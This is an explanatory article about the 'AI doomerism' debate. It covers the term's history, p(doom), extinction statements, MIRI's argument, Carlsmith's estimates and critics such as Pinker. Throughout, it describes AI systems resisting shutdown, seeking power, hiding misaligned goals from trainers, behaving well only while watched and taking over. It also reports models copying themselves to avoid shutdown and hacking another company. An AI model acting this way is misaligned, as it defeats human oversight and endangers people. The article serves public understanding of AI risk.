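# AI doomerism: the claim that advanced AI could end humanity, its critics, and the charge that it justifies restricting knowledge

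## What "AI doomerism" means and what its critics accuse it of

"AI doomerism" is a usually hostile name for the view that advanced artificial intelligence may well kill everyone. In the strict sense, a doomer thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction, but many writers apply the word to anyone who takes the possibility seriously, including some of the most cited scientists in the field and the heads of several companies that build AI. Some critics think the prediction is false. Others are more concerned with how people use it, and charge that talk of extinction serves to justify control over who may do AI research, who may hold a powerful model and what anyone may publish.

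### Where the word came from

The word "doomer" is older than the AI debate. The etymologist Barry Popik found only rare uses before February 2005, when it took hold on a message board about "peak oil", the point at which world oil production begins to fall. That month, one member sorted the board's best-known contributors into optimists, moderates and doomers, and described the doomers as people who thought it was all over for the human race. A few weeks later, another member told a self-described doomer that the label did not fit, because nobody who thought effort was futile would write a book and hundreds of posts about the problem.

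The word moved from oil to climate. By 2018 users of the forum 4chan were drawing "the Doomer" as a man in his twenties, dressed in black, who had stopped trying. A year later the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in a *New Yorker* essay that climate catastrophe was no longer avoidable, and the dispute over the essay introduced general readers to the word. A doomer in this setting is a fatalist. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked "doomist" writing, arguing that it leads to the same inaction as denial.

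That meaning fits the AI debate badly, because hardly anyone in it thinks extinction is certain and effort pointless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the person critics most often have in mind, thinks extinction is very probable and has spent much of his career trying to prevent it. Few people who share this view chose the label. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who studies people working on AI safety, said in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that he had never heard one of them call themselves a doomer. In the same article, the technology ethicist Brian Green said that using the word mostly marks the speaker as an "effective accelerationist", part of an online movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. However, some people who work on AI risk in Berkeley use it among themselves as plain shorthand.

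Members of LessWrong, the web forum where much of the argument about AI risk began, have objected that the word "doomer" turns a belief about evidence into an identity, which makes it harder for people to change their minds and easier for others to dismiss them without addressing the argument. They also object that the word is vague. When one member asked around at a party, some people said a doomer was someone who puts the chance of extinction at 80% or more, while others included anyone who was worried, even at 5%. A critic on the forum fairly replied that a movement that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme will get some name from its opponents, and that this one has not settled on a name for itself.

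Even people who share much of the worry use "doomerism" for a view they reject. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the "frontier labs" that make the most capable AI models. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asked readers to avoid doomerism, by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk. He also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" in 2026 than in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei was posing as the reasonable man between two extremes and attacking people for speaking plainly.

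### What the word runs together

The term "AI doomerism" covers several separate views. One is that extinction is likely, which is Yudkowsky's position. Another is that the risk of extinction is high enough to act on. A person who puts the chance at 10% expects humanity to survive but may still want costly precautions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains why by pointing out that almost nobody would board a plane with those odds of crashing.

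The third view, about policy, is that AI development should stop, at least for a time. It does not follow from either of the others. Some people who think the danger is grave still favour continuing, because they believe that only work with advanced systems will produce methods for making them safe. A person can also want a halt because of concerns about jobs or power bills, without having any opinion about extinction. Much bad argument about doomers comes from quoting people who hold the second view as if they held the first or third.

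### p(doom)

"p(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The term apparently dates from a May 2009 comment on LessWrong by the programmer Tim Tyler, a sceptic who was writing about the end of the world in general. He asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), citing the Doomsday Clock, which scientists had kept within minutes of midnight for half a century, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had drawn attention by giving a probability of 0.5 in a book about humanity's prospects. Tyler suspected that people who announce a catastrophe usually already have a plan to save the world, and he added that fear is good marketing. Critics of AI doomerism still make this accusation.

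For years, p(doom) was shorthand among LessWrong readers and AI researchers. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and two founders of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began warning publicly of the risks. Axios reported that a resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 then introduced the idea to millions of people.

Two people who give the same p(doom) may differ on which outcomes count as doom, what period the estimate covers, and whether it assumes that someone builds the dangerous kind of AI. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, has put the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chance of extinction from building it at about 20%. Quoting either figure alone as his p(doom) would be misleading.

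Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, also thought the term useless for persuasion, because accelerationists answer that the number is made up. Yudkowsky dislikes it too. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he compared it to people at parties swapping invented dates for AI's arrival. He would rather people told each other the least demanding policy they think would prevent extinction. That would at least move the conversation to policy, which is what the dispute over restriction is about.

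### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The best-known statement of the second view, that extinction is likely enough to act on, appeared on May 30, 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, had suggested one sentence instead of a letter so that more people could agree to it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that, according to its preamble, the statement was meant to make severe risks easier to talk about.

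The statement was news because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton, Bengio, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Meta's leaders had not signed. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the total at more than 350.

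Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed an open letter asking labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Executives of the major AI companies did not sign it. The Statement was easier for them to sign because it gave no probability or date and asked for no particular measure, so signers did not have to believe extinction was likely or agree to slow down.

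Company heads' warnings about their own product immediately aroused suspicion. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reported some of it. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that the Center's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected with AI executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had similarly asked for rules and then helped write them. Economists call this danger regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had already argued in March that apocalyptic talk helped OpenAI's marketing. Kantrowitz was speculating and offered no evidence about who paid for the Statement, but the commercial interest was real, and nothing in the Statement ruled out the use he feared.

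Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) gave a more developed reply in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that AI might be making extinction more likely, but objected that the industry leaders who signed were those best placed to gain power through AI, and that the regulations those leaders had proposed elsewhere would "further cement their power". They also argued that if current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. If the danger was distant, they said, harms that AI was already doing should come first.

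Many signatories probably believed that the danger was an unknown number of years away and needed long preparation, a position the dilemma leaves out. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said at the time that societies can manage several risks at once. The assumption that the danger is distant has also weakened since 2023. By January 2026, Amodei thought that AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields might be only one or two years away.

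### Four terms

The Statement did not explain how AI would cause extinction. Most accounts start from *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The main danger would be *misalignment*, in which such a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Misalignment is possible because developers train a model on vast amounts of text and many tasks and then find out how it behaves, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Amodei likens this process to growing something.

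*Recursive self-improvement* means AI that designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. This could leave less time to correct mistakes. Amodei wrote that AI already produced much of Anthropic's code, and that one generation of models might be building the next on its own within a year or two.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so its maker cannot recall it after release. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Bengio, found that such models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. The policy institute IISD, summarising the report's 2026 edition, noted that their misuse is especially hard to prevent and trace. A rule that binds a few frontier labs is therefore much less effective once people can run a comparable model on thousands of private computers. People who fear AI see this as a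 reason to restrict the release of models, while their critics think that safety policy then becomes control of knowledge.

### The charge of restricting knowledge

Critics make this charge in three versions, and they do not always notice when they pass from one to another.

The *consequence* version holds that the belief would justify sweeping control if people accepted it. If AI might kill all eight billion people alive, a measure that cuts the probability by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives in expectation, and few restrictions on research seem to do that much harm. A government could use this reasoning to justify requiring licences to train models, monitoring computers, keeping scientific findings secret and imprisoning those who disobey. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued along these lines that strict licensing and surveillance would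 concentrate power and might roll back the gains of the Enlightenment.

This version doesn't require the believers to be insincere, or even wrong. Its weak point is the inference that high stakes justify control. The calculation above leaves out the harm that controls do and the chance that they fail, and Howard himself expected them to be ineffective or worse. Amodei accepts the danger but rejects the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, and he asks for limited rules until there is evidence to support stronger ones. To know how many doomers reason as he does, we have to look at what they have actually proposed.

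The *pretext* version of the charge is that advocates want control and use fear to get it. Critics accuse companies of wanting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. The accusation against campaigners is usually less exact. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* counts them among several factions that seek to cripple AI through "weaponized regulation", but somebody who wants to cripple AI out of fear of it is not pretending. People can also benefit from a belief they sincerely hold. Jesse McCrosky, a researcher at Mozilla, told TechTarget that the AI safety community holds many true believers, but also that their message is self-serving because it directs money to the work they already want to do. To support the pretext version, a critic needs evidence of conduct that fear would not explain, such as a company lobbying for limits on others while exempting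 itself.

The *effect* version claims that talk of doom has caused restrictions, whatever anyone intended. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said that worries about AI destroying humanity had led to the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licences for AI work. CMSWire reported the remark a week after President Biden had signed an executive order that placed some restraints on AI development. But Ng was talking about a proposal, which by itself restricts nobody. To support the effect version, a critic has to point to an actual law, a model or finding that somebody withheld, or a prosecution. Governments and companies restrict AI because of cyberattacks, rivalry between states and ordinary commercial secrecy, so the critic also has to show that the restriction would not exist, or would be milder, without the talk of extinction.

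## The case that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone

The claim that AI could end humanity may be true however people use it, and its proponents have a detailed argument. The fullest popular statement of that argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think the future of AI is mostly hard to predict, but that it is easy to predict that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. MIRI's online essay *The Problem* (2025) makes the case more briefly.

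As a sympathetic reviewer explained in *Book Review*, the book's title means that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. The reviewer agreed, but would have put "probably" before "dies". Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim complete certainty either. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, they compare the title to a warning shouted to a friend about to drink poison, when nobody would stop to mention that a miracle cure is possible. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively, by which it means a worldwide halt under a treaty.

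### Developers do not choose the goals

The argument starts from how developers train AI systems, which doesn't involve writing goals into them. Developers design only the learning algorithm, which adjusts a huge network of numbers until the network's outputs score well, and nobody can yet identify a goal by inspecting the finished network. MIRI quotes Hinton comparing this to designing the principle of evolution, which then produces the animals.

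Yudkowsky and Soares count an AI as having a goal if it keeps working toward a particular result, even if it feels nothing about that result. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, presumably feels nothing about winning, but when an opponent blocks one plan, it looks for another way to win. They expect advanced AI to behave this way because long tasks require it. A system running a large engineering project has to keep pursuing its objective when its plans fail, and companies are trying to build systems that can do this.

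The next step in the argument is that these goals will be the wrong ones. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI's favourite comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which served that end well enough until people invented junk food. Similarly, an AI system might acquire a substitute for the goal its developers intended, and the two might lead to different behaviour only once the system was powerful enough to find new ways of satisfying the substitute.

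Researchers distinguish "outer alignment", the problem of specifying a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue without limit, from "inner alignment", the problem of getting a system to adopt any intended goal at all. MIRI regards inner alignment as the more basic problem because, in its view, developers do not yet have a dependable way to give a system the goal they choose.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith does not find the comparison with evolution especially strong evidence, because human developers are trying to prevent a mismatch between the training target and the resulting goals, and evolution was not. That seems right. The example shows that a simple training target can yield quite different goals, but not how often this will happen when the trainers know about the problem, look for it and correct what they find. MIRI answers that correction may only teach a system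 to hide the signs of a mismatch, but that is a further claim about how training works and needs its own evidence.

### Intelligence does not guarantee good goals

The *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. It is meant to counter the hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out for itself that killing people is wrong. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. As it becomes more intelligent, it will get better at losing, but it will not come to see that it ought to win, or to relieve poverty, even after it has learned what people mean by "ought".

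The thesis is weaker than it is sometimes presented. As Carlsmith points out, it concerns what is possible in principle, and intelligent systems could still tend strongly towards some goals in practice. It therefore rebuts the claim that a superintelligence must be good, but doesn't show that it will be bad. MIRI goes further and argues that most possible goals would be very bad for humanity. But training does not pick a goal at random. Developers train models on human writing and select for conduct that people like, which could make the rare good goals much more likely. The argument therefore depends on the claim that training misses its target by enough to matter.

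### Most goals reward taking control

A superintelligence whose goal had nothing to do with people would still be lethal, the argument goes, because of *instrumental convergence*: systems with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate steps useful. With more energy, materials and computers, a system can do more of almost anything. It can do nothing further for its goal if someone switches it off, and its future efforts will go to something else if someone changes that goal. A system therefore needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, only competence at pursuing a goal. In MIRI's example, an AI that is trying to move a ball up a hill will treat a person who gets in its way much as it treats a wall.

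MIRI infers three dangers from this. First, people need air, sunlight, water and food, and a superintelligence could use that matter and energy for something else. Second, people are potential rivals, if only because they could build another superintelligence with a different goal. Third, even an AI with nothing to fear from people might kill them as a side effect of construction, for example by filling the planet with waste heat from factories that build more factories. None of this requires the AI to hate people, just as a construction crew doesn't need to hate the crabgrass it clears from a site.

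Some economists argue from the law of comparative advantage that a superintelligence might find it worthwhile to keep people around and trade with them, since a stronger party can still gain from trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this holds only while the stronger party gains more from trade than from taking over. Horses did useful work until cars replaced them, and their owners then had the surplus horses slaughtered.

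Researchers have also tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad sets out five challenges that face many of these theorems, including one that Soares wrote with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen in 2015. It is not enough to show that power is useful. Money is useful to nearly everyone, but most people do not rob banks for it. Proponents have to show that an AI system would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity, because it had no competing aims to restrain it and no easier way to achieve its goals. Laboratory evidence is suggestive. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a *Wall Street Journal* explainer from September 2026, describes research in which models learned to seek power and tried to avoid shutdown, for example by attempting to copy themselves to another server. This shows that some systems behave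 this way in some conditions, but it does not establish a general rule about goals.

### People would lose, and could not try again

The book's sixth chapter, "We'd Lose" (*Resources for Chapter 6*), argues that AI will not stop for long at human level, and that humans would have no hope of winning a contest against AI above that level. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. Evolution could not easily enlarge the human brain because the birth canal limits the size of the skull, but developers can enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips. In the board game Go, the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human player in three days, without studying a single human game.

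MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal and never sleep. Each week they would do about two hundred years' worth of thinking. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance at that rate, because experiments and construction take time, but it expects such minds to find ways to need fewer experiments. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, from the blog Cold Takes, argues that even this much superiority is unnecessary. It sets aside motive and supposes that AI systems with merely human-like skill at research and planning all worked together to overthrow humanity. It concludes that people would still be in trouble. Separating capability from motive is useful because someone can accept that AI would win a war but doubt that it would start one.

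The last premise is that superintelligence can't be made safe the way engineers usually make a technology safe, by watching it go wrong and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons. If the first serious failure kills everyone, nobody is left to fix anything. Earlier tests may also mislead, because a system that cannot yet overpower humanity has reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Similarly, you would learn little about whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they knew you were watching.

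In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021), Soares and Carlsmith disagree about whether society will be able to learn from smaller AI failures before a fatal one. Carlsmith doubts that AI will be deployed all at once. He expects developers to release systems in limited settings, see what goes wrong and withdraw them when they misbehave. He also expects "warning shots", failures serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. Soares thinks there will be few of these, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage will probably be close to able to kill everyone. He also thinks society would fail to act on them. Covid-19 was an enormously damaging warning about pandemics, and governments did not respond by stopping research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling, but points to how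 strongly the world reacted to the much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before someone stopped it, he would expect research bans and even threats to bomb computing centres. Soares agrees that such an event might change minds, but does not expect the first disaster to fall within so narrow a range.

There have since been some warnings, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models being tested hacked another AI company. These count against the idea that the first visible failure must be the last. But they do not show that developers can learn to control much stronger systems by studying weak ones, which is the most important part of the premise.

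### Which premises are philosophical

Orthogonality is a philosophical claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and people argue about it with thought experiments and theories of morality. The core of instrumental convergence is also philosophical, since it follows from what it means to pursue a goal competently. The rest of the case is empirical: what goals training produces, whether real systems seek power as a competent planner would, how much a large advantage in intelligence would help in a physical conflict, and whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes this division easier to see by restating the premises of Carlsmith's report as claims that researchers can check, such as the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

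The two philosophical premises are the best-known part of the case, and critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker have spent much effort on them, but both could be true and the risk still be small. A reviewer for Lawfare thought the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. These are empirical questions about systems that do not exist yet, and anyone who puts the risk at 90% has to be confident about all three. Yudkowsky and Soares are, but their confidence comes from judgement about indirect evidence and cannot be derived from the two premises.

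### The routes to extinction, and why the details may not matter

Proponents describe two kinds of danger. One is misuse, in which a person uses a capable AI to do something terrible, such as creating new viruses. The other is losing control of the AI itself, which is the book's subject. Misuse doesn't require a misaligned or superintelligent system, so someone can reject every premise above and still fear it.

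In loss-of-control scenarios, proponents most often mention disease as the way AI could kill everyone. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI, told CNN in a story republished by Scripps News that a sufficiently strategic system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Soares suggested that it might use an automated laboratory instead. In another scenario, robots become able to build power plants, factories and more robots, after which AI would no longer depend on people for anything. In others, an AI tricks two nuclear powers into war or disables the infrastructure that modern societies need. The *Wall Street Journal* explainer also describes outcomes in which nobody dies, such as people gradually surrendering control until they are comfortable but unable to direct their own future.

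Specialists have found many gaps in these stories. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that producing a working pathogen depends on getting the sequence, temperature and environment right, and that the most likely result is failure. He added that designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but that controls on materials and supply chains keep the weapons rare. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, noted that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet.

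Soares regards such replies as beside the point. He worries about an AI that could start from almost nothing and end up with something better than existing nuclear weapons, so it would not need to seize them. The usual analogy is to an amateur playing chess against Stockfish. He can be sure that he will lose, but he cannot say which moves will beat him, since if he could foresee them he would be as good as Stockfish. MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, who extends the analogy by treating the whole world as a larger chessboard. MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to work.

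The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. One can predict an outcome without predicting the path to it, and refuting individual scenarios does not refute the general claim. But people are confident that Stockfish will win because it has won a vast number of games, and in chess both sides start with equal pieces and skill decides nearly everything. There is no comparable record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence, and Xing argues that much in the physical world depends on materials, time and access. The analogy applies only if such conflicts are enough like chess. Khlaaf makes the related objection that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. If no failed scenario can count against the prediction, its supporters need to explain what would.

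### The less certain version

Most prominent people who worry about extinction give much lower figures than MIRI does. The figures also measure different things.

The most direct estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that studies how to align future AI systems. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI “could kill all humans”* reports that on 9 September 2026 he wrote that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his own view, not Anthropic's. He later said that the risk from the models available today was low.

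Hinton has given several estimates of the risk. MIRI quotes an undated remark in which his figure for governments was a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next 20 years, and another, from April 2024, in which he put "the existential threat" at more than 50%. By September 2026 the figure being cited was a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. These numbers don't establish a trend. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

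Amodei's best-known estimate, which he gave at an Axios event in 2025, is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That phrase could include a lasting dictatorship or the collapse of society, so citing the figure as his estimate of the chance that everyone dies misquotes him. Axios also gives his range as 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome".

Christiano is the most careful about definitions. In 2023 he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, separate from his estimates for extinction and for an irreversibly spoiled future, according to Longterm Wiki. People could lose control of civilisation and survive, or die in large numbers without a takeover. He gave no number when he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Axios reported that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die"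 if that happens. His view on loss of control is close to that of Yudkowsky and Soares, but he leaves room for better alignment to arrive in time and says only that most people "could" die.

The two camps share most of the premises but hold them with different confidence. Someone who puts the risk at 10% or 20% thinks alignment may well turn out to be manageable, but that nobody knows. Yudkowsky and Soares think that what is already known about current methods makes success very unlikely. The camps also disagree about tactics. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander wrote that both sides honestly believe their position, and that each also thinks its own message is more persuasive. The moderates want to keep the trust of industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of hedged statements and may act on a plain one.

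### A worked example: Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith is one of the few who showed how he reached his figure. His report for the foundation Open Philanthropy considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He broke the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Soares later gave his own probabilities for the same premises.

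| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 95% |
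| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 69%** |

Each probability is conditional on the premises before it, so the chance that all six hold is their product: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051. An "existential catastrophe" here means a drastic and lasting loss of what humanity's future could have been worth, whether through extinction or something else.

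Small changes to the inputs change the result a lot. If we raise each of the first five numbers by ten percentage points and leave the sixth alone, the product is 12%. If we lower them by ten points instead, it is under 2%. Yet few people could justify choosing 40% rather than 50% for a premise of this kind. The first two premises together leave a 48% chance that such systems do not become feasible by 2070 or that there is no strong reason to build them. Someone who now regards both premises as settled can set them to 100%, and the rest of Carlsmith's numbers then give about 10%.

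Using low and high values that he found plausible, Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate shifted between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers. People who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they tend to give each uncertain step something near 50%. With *n* steps, this pushes the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". His standard example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump about even odds at each,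 and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who gets through the first few stages probably has some strength that will help him in the rest, so Silver should have made the later probabilities much higher. Soares found the bias in his own estimate, which was 77% when he used a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument and 69% when he used all six premises.

The result also depends on which probabilities are multiplied. Soares made up an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), alignment turns out to be fairly easy (75%) and researchers are competent and careful (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival, which makes doom look likely. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that catastrophe in Carlsmith's model requires every condition to hold, whereas in Soares's, failing any one condition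 is enough. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly objects that the report examines how the world might avoid a catastrophe when it should examine how the world reaches a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

Carlsmith accepted that the bias exists, and had tried to reduce it with the three-premise version, which also came to about 5%. But he pointed out that some arguments do have many steps. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, the probabilities should be multiplied. He thought the case for catastrophe needs at least three separate things to be true: that people build the AI, that alignment is hard, and that they fail at it. The three conditions in the survival example are not all necessary, because people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with mediocre researchers.

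The objection is a good reason not to rely on the 5% figure, but it explains only part of the gap between the two men's estimates. Soares used the same six steps and got 69%. Much of the difference comes from the third and fifth rows of the table, which concern how hard it is to build a system that will not seek power and whether a serious failure would grow into a total one. If Carlsmith had used Soares's numbers for those two rows and kept his own for the rest, his product would have been 27%.

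## The case that the extinction argument is mistaken

The fullest recent exchange over the extinction argument began as a quarrel on social media. On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate because Pinker kept describing fears of extinction as preposterous. Six days later Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He wrote that debates with an audience vote reward clever put-downs and do little to establish the truth, and he set out his objections in writing instead. Alexander replied with his own open letter. Pinker's second response, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), appeared in the magazine Quillette on 23 November and is about six times as long as his first.

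Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Hollis Robbins, writing as the novelist Ayn Rand in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), observed that both men think AI is dangerous and want it regulated, and that neither wants it banned. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. Alexander puts the chance of extinction at about 20%, and wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow down. They disagree about whether very capable AI could plausibly lead to everyone's death.

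Hardly any prominent critic says that AI could not possibly cause human extinction. Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun dispute how it would happen, and if they are right, extinction from AI is very unlikely at any date. Other critics accept that superintelligence may come but deny that it is close, or that anyone can put a probability on what it would do.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

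Pinker first argues that doomers misunderstand intelligence. He says they treat it as an amount of power and extrapolate from animals to dull humans, then to clever humans, and finally to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. It is also limited by what it can learn about the world, which takes observation and experiment. On this view, adding computing power will not produce a machine that can solve every problem.

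Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the argument depends only on that. If each generation improves on the last, and nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just below human level, some later generation will surpass humans. He also cites evidence that abilities rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. In AI, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Alexander concedes that current models are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, but he expects even their weakest abilities to surpass ours as progress continues.

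He also cites a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which pretends to prove that machines could never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A snake, for example, is longer than a person but much thinner. But a cruise ship is still plainly bigger than a person.

Correlated benchmark scores refute the idea that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, since models good at translation tend to be good at programming. They are a much weaker answer to Pinker's point about experiment, because they don't show how far a system could get in biology or manufacturing by thought alone. MIRI expects a superhuman mind to need fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many fewer. The political writer Richard Hanania, who discussed the question with Pinker by email in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, had argued that intelligence brings diminishing returns. If so, a system far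 more intelligent than humans might have only a modest advantage in practice.

Pinker's forecasts have done badly. By Alexander's account, Pinker has doubted since 2019 that models would get much more intelligent. In 2022 he guessed that larger models would keep failing at simple problems, such as counting the trophies on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. GPT-4 could do this easily. In 2023 he noted that models could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. An unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. IT之家 reported that Pinker now admits he underestimated language models.

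These failures are a good reason to ignore any prediction from Pinker that progress is about to stall. They don't refute his point about experiment, because a system can find and check a mathematical proof without learning anything new about the physical world.

### Why would a machine want control?

Pinker also argues that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Humans have both, but that is because evolution gave us both, and engineers can build one without the other. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, made the same argument in 2019. In a *Scientific American* essay called "Don't Fear the Terminator", he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that AI never had to compete for survival, so it has no survival instinct and no resulting impulse to rule. (The physicist David Deutsch objects on quite different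 grounds, that a machine able to think as we do would be a person.)

The usual reply is instrumental convergence, which Stuart Russell illustrated in a 2019 online exchange with LeCun. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and it can disable a person who might switch it off. The robot's best plan for getting the coffee includes disabling that person, even though it has no emotions. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that Pinker's phrase "alpha-male lust for domination" described something their side had never claimed.

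LeCun answered that people would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine such an open-ended objective without safeguards. That may be true, but it is now a claim about engineers rather than the machine's drives. Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence does not by itself produce ambition, which refutes the danger as films portray it but does not refute MIRI's argument.

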